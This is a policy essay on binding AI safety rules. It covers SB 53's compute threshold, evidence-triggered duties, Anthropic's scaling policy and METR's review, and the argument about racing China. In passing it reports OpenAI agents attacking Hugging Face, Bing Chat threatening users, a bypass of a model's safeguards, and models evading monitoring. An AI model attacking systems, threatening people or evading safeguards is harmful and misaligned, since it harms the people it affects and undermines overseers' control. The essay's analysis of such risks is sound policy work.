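California's compute threshold is a good test of whether early rules become outdated. SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. New York's legislature used the same number when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) counts the New York and Illinois frameworks among those that SB 53 inspired, so a flaw in California's definition could matter well beyond California.

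Such a flaw became visible on 4 December 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal about how to pace AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan explained that algorithms had improved quickly, so the amount of computing is no longer enough to judge what a model can do.

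Counting the later stages of training doesn't close the gap. SB 53 already includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Kaplan's figure also includes them, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

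SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold, and one such model is enough to make it a frontier developer. But developers must publish a report with each release only for frontier models, so a model below the threshold needs no report, however capable it is. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under SB 53.

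A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as training budgets grow and more models cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use such thresholds must either deal with many models or keep raising them. Without updates, a threshold could cover hundreds of unremarkable models while missing efficient ones that are more dangerous.

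This is close to what Amodei predicted. His own proposals have the same weakness, since the June plan also starts from a compute threshold. In July 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise SB 1047's threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models as knowledge improved. After Kaplan's disclosure, California may need to lower its threshold instead. A threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would catch more of the efficient models. But David Sacks complained on 30 November that it would also burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

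The old threshold has left SB 53 covering too little, rather than forcing anyone to run thousands of useless tests. An executive who believes in a 10 percent risk of catastrophe should want a better threshold, because without the law no model would be covered.

Compute has the advantage that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation, and advised regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

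Finding those other measures has been hard. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each lab adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on pretraining alone might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment risks. Kaplan would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new AI. Amodei now wants laws that depend on this science, even though it is not settled.

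### Ways to keep a rule adaptable

Most people who reply to the ossification argument accept its premise and propose designing the rule differently. A legislature can, for instance, delegate technical details to an agency. Under a late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations by January 2027, and every year after, to update which models the law covered. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new act. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities, which directly addresses the problem of efficient models.

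SB 53 has a much weaker mechanism, because California's technology department can only make recommendations to the legislature. The department must review the law's definitions every year, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both criteria favour a threshold based on compute, so the department may well recommend keeping the current one when it ought to question it.

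Anthropic's first letter shows why legislatures hesitate to delegate more. The company worried that the Frontier Model Division would have "very wide latitude" and might follow a political agenda. That fear is reasonable, but it conflicts with the fear of rigid rules, because the discretion that lets an agency quickly correct a bad test also lets it quickly impose one. An executive who rejects both fixed statutes and agencies with discretion rules out almost every form of binding rule. Amodei's June proposal is a compromise in which the statute would fix the four risks that can justify blocking a model, and evaluators would work out how to test for them.

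A law can also expire unless the legislature renews it. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) recommends such sunset clauses, along with data on whether a law is working. Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, was responding to Amodei's January 2026 warning that it was "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology moves fast. But a deadlocked legislature would let good rules lapse along with bad ones, which would be a serious loss if the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. It would be safer to let only the technical requirements expire and keep the underlying duty.

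Another approach is to require an outcome and let the developer choose the method. SB 1047 did this by barring the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 likewise prescribes no particular standard for managing catastrophic risks. Under this approach, developers can adopt a better test as soon as one exists. Outcome duties work well for car exhaust because an inspector can measure it. But nobody can observe whether a model will cause a catastrophe until it is too late, so officials end up judging the developer's precautions and need some standard for judging them.

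Licensed private evaluators, which Amodei has suggested since 2024, could update their tests as the science changes, without waiting for a legislature. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, license the evaluators to test against that limit, and could withdraw the licence of one that missed dangers. However, evaluators whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies itself.

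### How quickly rules have changed

A statute can stay in force long after the technology it covers has changed. A 1986 American law gives stored email weaker protection after 180 days, which made some sense when few people left mail on a server that long, but Congress had still not removed the distinction almost four decades later. Letting an agency set the rules doesn't guarantee quick updates either. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, yet the agency's 1978 limit for lead stood until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent.

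Controls on AI chips have changed much faster. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed a chip that stayed just within one of the limits, and the department rewrote the rule the following October. These cases were hand-picked, so they prove little about the average rule. But the chip rule is the one most like a compute threshold, and an agency that cared about the result needed a year to fix it.

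California has also been quick to reopen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Still, Ziosi expects California's early decisions in implementing SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

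AI changes so much in a year that even an adaptable rule will often be somewhat out of date. An executive with a high estimate of the risk could therefore reasonably oppose a statute full of test procedures, or want one requirement postponed until a usable test exists. But this doesn't justify opposing every binding rule, since a law can require safety plans, outside testing and regular revision without saying how each test must work. Anthropic's position in 2024 was consistent in this sense, although it relied too much on liability.

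Amodei no longer raises this objection to mandatory testing or to a power to block models, but in June 2026 he still raised it against harsher measures. He wrote that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stronger powers, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Five months later he was asking for a power to halt training.

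## Should rules wait for evidence of danger?

The executives' second reason is that legislators should see evidence of a specific danger before they impose duties to prevent it. Amodei gave a mild version of this in June 2026, when he wrote that governments shouldn't get ahead of themselves. Some people who give this reason would pass an evidence-triggered rule now, meaning a law whose strict duties begin only when someone observes a specified sign of danger. Others want legislators to wait until the evidence improves, and don't say what evidence would be enough.

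### How a trigger works

Legislators writing an evidence-triggered rule have to name a capability or an incident, say how to measure it, and set the duty that follows. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with the evaluation group METR, went through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment on "if-then commitments." Under these commitments, if a model has a dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and must delay the model until they are ready.

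In his example, the capability is expert advice on weapons. The rule applies once a model could give a college-educated attacker with six months and perhaps $50,000 a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that prevents even a determined user from getting that advice. It must also guard the model's parameters well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release or even keep the model.

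The capability is hard to measure. The ideal experiment would have novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody can allow. Researchers can have volunteers work with a harmless pathogen instead, or record a human expert advising novices and turn the transcripts into test questions. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as quizzes in biology and chemistry. A model that fails such a quiz is probably no use as an adviser, but one that passes might still be useless in a real laboratory. Testers can also miss an ability by prompting the model badly. Karnofsky therefore suggested that the duty begin when tests show that the capability is near.

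Such a rule is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests. Karnofsky saw the companies' voluntary policies as prototypes, and thought regulators might have something fit to write into law in about two years, around the autumn of 2026. He also thought the law should be stricter than anything developers would choose for themselves.

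### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would also help governments decide when to act. For instance, if a model could help someone produce a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add its own safeguards and take its evidence to legislators and competitors.

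In practice, the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February 2026 post about the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, partly because developers have stronger models by the time such a study ends. The company had applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, at a cost it called reasonable. But evidence that left its own staff unsure was unlikely to persuade anyone who opposed regulation.

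The February revision also removed Anthropic's statement that it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Many people had taken this as a promise. Semafor reported that the company had replaced this "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

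*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were milder. They pointed out that an escape clause, narrow at first and broader from the second version on, had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, although the company allowed people to think the promise was firm. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund added that if no company could stop alone without falling behind, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

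Four months later, Amodei called for mandatory testing and a power to block releases. He took the threat Claude Mythos Preview posed to cybersecurity as proof that models had become strategically important to nations, and he expected biological risks to follow.

Amodei had said only loosely beforehand what evidence would be enough. The plan behind the transparency laws was to legislate further if the risks became more definite. In January 2026 he still thought that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone then had, but he named no test, score or incident that would be sufficient. The evidence that persuaded him came from cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy had no threshold. The policy had only ever placed them under "active assessment", and the February revision dropped the references to them. Williams and Freund guess that the company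 had come to think cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Amodei can fairly reply that this supports his argument about rigid lists, since the danger that arrived first wasn't on the list. Mythos Preview also would not have triggered a law that used Anthropic's own thresholds. Because Amodei had not said what evidence would end his wait, nobody in 2025 could have told his waiting apart from stalling. In hindsight his waiting looks sincere, because when the evidence came he asked for rules that would bind his own company. He also worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

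### What waiting costs at ten percent

Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the rule is 10 percent, and the rule would remove all of that risk if it were in force in time. If legislators pass it now, no risk is left. Suppose instead that they wait for a warning, that one comes before the catastrophe 70 percent of the time, and that they then act in time in half of those cases. Waiting would prevent the catastrophe 35 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5), which would lower the risk from 10 percent to 6.5 percent.

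If catastrophe means that everyone dies, 6.5 points of risk equal 520 million expected deaths. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $650,000 to each American, and no testing law costs close to that much. At p = 0.1 percent, the same delay costs each American $6,500, and someone with that estimate could reasonably wait before adopting a very expensive rule.

In general, waiting leaves p × (1 − w × a), where w is the chance of a warning and a is the chance that the law then acts in time:

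| Chance of a warning first | Chance the law then acts in time | Risk left, of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 70% | 90% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.2 |

The example favors acting now in one respect, because it assumes that a rule written today would work perfectly. Suppose instead that the science is too immature for that, and that only a rule written after the warning would work perfectly, because legislators would then understand the danger. Waiting would still remove 35 percent of the risk, so it would be better than passing a rule today that removed less.

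But legislators can pass a rule now and a better one later, unless the early rule makes the later one harder to pass. Suppose they adopt a poor rule now that removes a fifth of the risk, and replace it with the perfect one if a warning comes in time. That leaves 5.2 points of risk, compared with 6.5 if they wait. An opponent who relies on this argument has to explain why the early rule would make a better one harder to pass.

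Waiting for evidence of danger makes sense if warnings come early, lawmakers act quickly and the harm can be reversed. AI may well give some warnings. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage but alarmed several chief executives. Yet President Trump was still calling the risk a hoax in September 2026, so a warning that convinces the industry may not convince lawmakers. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier to discount the engineers' warnings.

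Legislation has been slow. In California, nearly twenty months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of the milder SB 53. Six months after Amodei said the risks had arrived, Congress had passed no binding safety rule. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, but it was formally voluntary, as Tech Policy Press (2026) noted.

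The executive branch can move much faster. In the same month, Anthropic took two models offline for all its customers in response to a federal directive that cited a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The government had acted within weeks, but the two sides had not agreed in advance on what would trigger action, so they argued about whether the evidence was good enough.

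Whether the harm is reversible depends on what a person means by catastrophe. A company can patch its software after a cyberattack, and a bank can usually restore its records, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Amodei notes that in biology attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. An executive whose ten percent estimate refers mostly to repairable damage therefore has some reason to wait for evidence, but one who means extinction or a permanent loss of control does not.

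### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while governments that wait may be unprepared or too late to act. The report mentioned two kinds of early-warning policy that could ease the dilemma. One makes new evidence of risk trigger specific safeguards, as in Karnofsky's example. The other requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

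The two policies differ most when the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic couldn't prove from its biology results that its models were either dangerous or safe. A rule that required proof of danger would therefore have imposed no obligations on the company, while one that required proof of safety would have kept the models off the market until safeguards were in place. For someone with a high estimate of the risk, the burden of proof matters at least as much as the choice of threshold.

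Opponents of early rules usually want proof of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems. A group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wanted a high standard of evidence for any "highly committal" policy. In the quoted passages, none of them specifies a finding that would be enough.

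The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. An executive who has publicly estimated that probability can't use this argument.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so demanding a high standard of proof means systematically neglecting some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers prefer to study what they can easily measure, and many of them work for the industry or take its money. Five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not disclose. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also kept asking that more research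 be done before anyone acted.

The comparison with tobacco shows that companies have a motive to ask for more evidence, but not that the danger from AI is real. Smokers had been dying of lung cancer in large numbers for years by 1965, when a doctor urged Congress to take no action on smoking without more positive evidence, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

Their argument is stronger where it distinguishes rules that limit what a developer may do with a model from rules that only govern how the developer works, such as requirements to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents. Ignorance about the danger can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties quickly, because the reports supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this second kind. In February 2025 they found nine of them fully in place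 in the European Union and one in the United States. SB 53 has since brought several to California.

Some object that the paperwork would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others fear that reporting duties would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but only if the information persuaded legislators, and they see no reason to keep such information from a democracy.

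Bommasani's group could reply that it never opposed such duties, since it also called for evaluation and incident reporting, although it didn't say what regulators should require. The main disagreement would then be over the powers to block a model or halt its training. On those powers, Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason for delay, though not a decisive one. Someone who puts the risk at ten percent should still weigh the harm that delay could do.

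### Who holds the evidence?

In November 2026 an outside group showed how much depends on information that only the developer has. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in February, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that since July the test has been whether Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

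In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

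METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. When they included models from all developers, the estimated factor fell to 1.4.

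The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, since publication might itself add to the danger, but it doesn't apply to sharing the evidence with a government agency that can keep it secret.

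In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

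If a law had halted training at a factor of two, an enormous amount of money would have depended on whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1. METR could only estimate it to be between 1.3 and 3, and Anthropic would have supplied the data. In fact, little depended on the answer, because under the February version of the policy, crossing the threshold committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

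Outside scrutiny did help. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a weak survey of its own staff. The evaluators' terms have also improved. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026), published in October, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company removed nothing. In November METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence.

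But Anthropic granted all of this access voluntarily. Where no law requires it, legislators who wait for evidence depend on what each company decides to show. The evidence may also become harder to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. And if development has doubled in speed, as much progress will happen during the year it takes to pass a law as used to happen in two.

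### When a ten percent estimate allows waiting

Waiting for a warning is less risky if a law already passed would impose stricter duties when one comes, because legislators wouldn't have to start from scratch. If such a trigger raises the chance of acting in time from 50 to 90 percent, waiting leaves 3.7 percentage points of risk instead of 6.5. Mandatory testing and reporting also make a warning more likely. If they raise that chance from 70 to 90 percent, 1.9 points remain. These percentages are only illustrations, but 1.9 points would still mean about 150 million expected deaths, so a trigger makes sense only when the stricter duty would be costly or badly aimed if it began today.

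An executive who thinks the risk is ten percent can therefore consistently favor delaying strict duties if he names the finding that should trigger them, wants someone other than the developer to test for it, and supports a law that would impose them automatically once it is found. The law also has to cover inconclusive results. Given how Anthropic's biology tests turned out, the safer default is to apply the duties unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold.

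Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require testing and independent evaluation at all times, and evaluators would see an unredacted risk report. In one version, the agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. It could fine a developer or block further models only after specified violations, for instance if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Failing to produce a report or to give evaluators enough time and access would also count as a violation, so a developer could not avoid penalties by withholding evidence.

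Amodei's position in 2025 met only part of this standard. He supported laws that would produce evidence, but did not say what evidence would be enough. Waiting with no stated trigger and no duty to disclose is much harder to defend if the chance of catastrophe is ten percent. It makes sense only if a clear warning will almost certainly come, companies will share it voluntarily, and legislators will then act within months.

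## Would binding rules hand the lead to China?

The executives' third reason could be reason enough to reject even a well-designed rule based on good evidence. They argue that if a law slows American developers but not Chinese ones, China may build the most powerful AI first, which would be more dangerous than having no law. This argument holds only if rules slow American companies, China would not slow down as well, and a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. How much worse also matters, because a rule that makes American AI safer can be worth losing some of the lead.

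### What OpenAI told Washington in 2025

Altman made the argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said he wanted American AI built on democratic values to prevail over "an authoritarian one". When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how close China was, Altman replied that American models were the best in the world, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly.

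Cruz then asked how much harm a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would do, and Altman famously answered, "disastrous". His answer looks narrower in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), which gives more of the exchange. He said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that America would fall behind if rules restricted its training data or kept it from building data centers and chips. He didn't say how long a safety test would take. Senator Brian Schatz pointed out that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far.

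OpenAI had put the case more systematically two months earlier, in its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. After China's DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It also said American states were creating "regulatory arbitrage" for China, because their laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted federal law to override these state laws, citing SB 1047 as an example, and proposed voluntary testing and export controls instead.

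Altman no longer argues this way. By September 2026 he was asking for American regulation and an agreement with Beijing. Huang's position on China has varied more than his support for moving fast. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about the number of new rules American states might pass. When CBS News asked him in September 2026 whether slowing down would hurt America's position against China, he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Taken literally, this means he would want the same speed even if China stopped developing AI.

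Zuckerberg still uses the argument. In an August 2026 essay, he stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

### How much time would a rule cost?

The effect on the American lead depends on the rule, and there are few good measurements. Transparency laws like SB 53 require documents that the leading developers mostly write anyway, so they probably delay nothing. Outside testing need not stop work either. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic while the company kept working. A compulsory wait, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan, would add a delay. Drug approval is an extreme example, typically taking seven or eight years, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If AI approval took anything like that long, it would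 be fair to call the effect on the American lead "disastrous".

The American lead is short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late in 2026.

A single one-month delay would use up a seventh of a seven-month lead, but a recurring delay would be more serious. Suppose each new generation of models takes six months, and a rule adds one idle month to each. If China did not slow down, the lead would last seven generations, or about four years. With three idle months per generation, it would be gone in under two years. So the objection has some force against the waiting period that Amodei proposes, but hardly any against SB 53.

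These figures overstate the loss for two reasons. A company can use the waiting time to run tests, prepare data and build computing capacity. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, including by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so slower American releases leave them less to copy.

Getting permits for a data center takes far longer than a safety test that lasts a few weeks. At the Senate hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft said that a federal wetlands permit was taking 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits usually took six to nine. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in an October submission that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. An executive who worries about losing months to China has more to gain from faster permits than from blocking a safety test.

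Some safety rules would even protect the lead. A rival that steals a model's parameters gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. A security rule that prevented one such theft could save more of the lead than months of testing would take away.

Smith also had a different race in mind, one won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. Losing customers to Chinese products counts as a cost in the inequality (C), not as added risk of catastrophe (s).

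### Would China slow down too?

China already has binding AI rules. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion piece in Eco-Business, makes this point against the view that global governance must start with America and its allies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 percent of those it ought to refuse. Further rules require labels on AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. In November 2026, the news portal 凤凰网 reported that China's economic planning agency had promised faster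 AI legislation, with safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

The registration system looks a lot like the prior approval that Altman called disastrous, and DeepSeek built R1 while it was in force. But the rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't restrict training. They also mostly cover content, especially political content. A national framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but it is voluntary. China's record therefore shows that a country can require approval for public AI services and stay close to the frontier, but not that China would accept limits on building the most powerful systems.

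The evidence is mixed on whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, arguing against a moratorium, cited a roadmap to superintelligence announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, with more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap is a company's plan, not a government program, but it suggests that at least one Chinese company is trying to build superintelligence.

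Chinese commentators also distrust the Americans who ask for restraint. Six days after Amodei's September essay, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an investigation by the state-run newspaper Global Times, concluded that the real motive for a slowdown was "maintaining market dominance". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The article noted that Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing had become public the day before the essay appeared, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. It also quoted David Sacks, who had called the proposal regulatory capture.

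Opponents in Washington say a slowdown would give China the lead, because they have in mind one where only American companies slow down. The Global Times says it would lock in America's lead, which is what would happen if both countries slowed down by the same amount, and Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model answers part of the charge of hypocrisy, but Beijing may still have reason to refuse a sincere offer.

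### A calculation for two countries

Even if China does not slow down at all, a binding rule can be worthwhile, depending on how much safer it makes American AI and how much more likely it makes a Chinese lead.

Say the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if an American developer leads, and a rule would cut it to 7 percent. Under Chinese leadership there is a 20 percent chance of an outcome just as bad. China starts with a 20 percent chance of leading. Without the rule, the total risk is

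0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

With the rule, and no change in who leads, it is

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 20% = 9.6%

Each percentage point that America's chance of leading loses to China's replaces a 7 percent risk with a 20 percent one, which adds 0.13 points to the total risk. The rule otherwise lowers the total by 2.4 points, so it raises the total only if it increases China's chance of leading by more than about 18 points, from 20 percent to more than 38 percent.

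If a and b are the risks of catastrophe under American leadership without and with the rule, k is the risk under Chinese leadership, and q is China's chance of leading without the rule, then the rule leaves the overall risk unchanged when it raises China's chance of leading by (1 − q)(a − b)/(k − b).

| American risk, without and with the rule | Risk under Chinese lead | China's initial chance of leading | Break-even shift toward China |
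|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 7% | 20% | 20% | 18 points |
| 10%, 7% | 20% | 50% | 12 points |
| 10%, 9% | 20% | 20% | 7 points |
| 10%, 7% | 50% | 20% | 6 points |
| 10%, 9% | 50% | 20% | 2 points |
| 10%, 7% | 10% | 20% | 80 points |

The argument about China holds easily in the fifth row, where the rule does little and a Chinese lead is very dangerous. It fails in the last row, because if Chinese AI is only as risky as unregulated American AI, the rule does no harm even if it is certain to give China the lead.

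Converting these shifts into months takes another assumption. Suppose America's lead averages seven months and follows a bell curve wide enough to give China its 20 percent chance of winning. Losing one month of lead would then add about 3.5 percentage points to China's chance. The rule in the first row would do harm only if it shortened the lead by more than about four and a half months, but the rule in the fifth row would do harm after only two and a half weeks. An idle wait of 90 days for each of two model generations would exceed the first limit if China kept its old pace. That is a reason to require a large safety gain from such a wait, or to get China to adopt one too.

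The 20 percent figure matters most and is the hardest to defend. If the catastrophe is loss of control, a Chinese lead is worse only to the extent that Chinese developers are more careless, or that a close race makes them so. OpenAI said in its submission that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit crimes. This is some evidence of weaker safeguards, but it comes from a competitor and concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

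Many people who worry about a Chinese lead fear a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, rather than extinction. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and he thinks AI could make repression much harder to escape. Someone may reasonably consider such a dictatorship as bad as extinction, but the same standard then has to apply in the United States, where a few people might use a decisive AI to seize power. If that possibility adds 5 points to the American risk with or without the rule, the figures in the first row become 15 and 12 percent, and the break-even shift rises from 18 points to 30.

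### What a lead is good for

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI avoids disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

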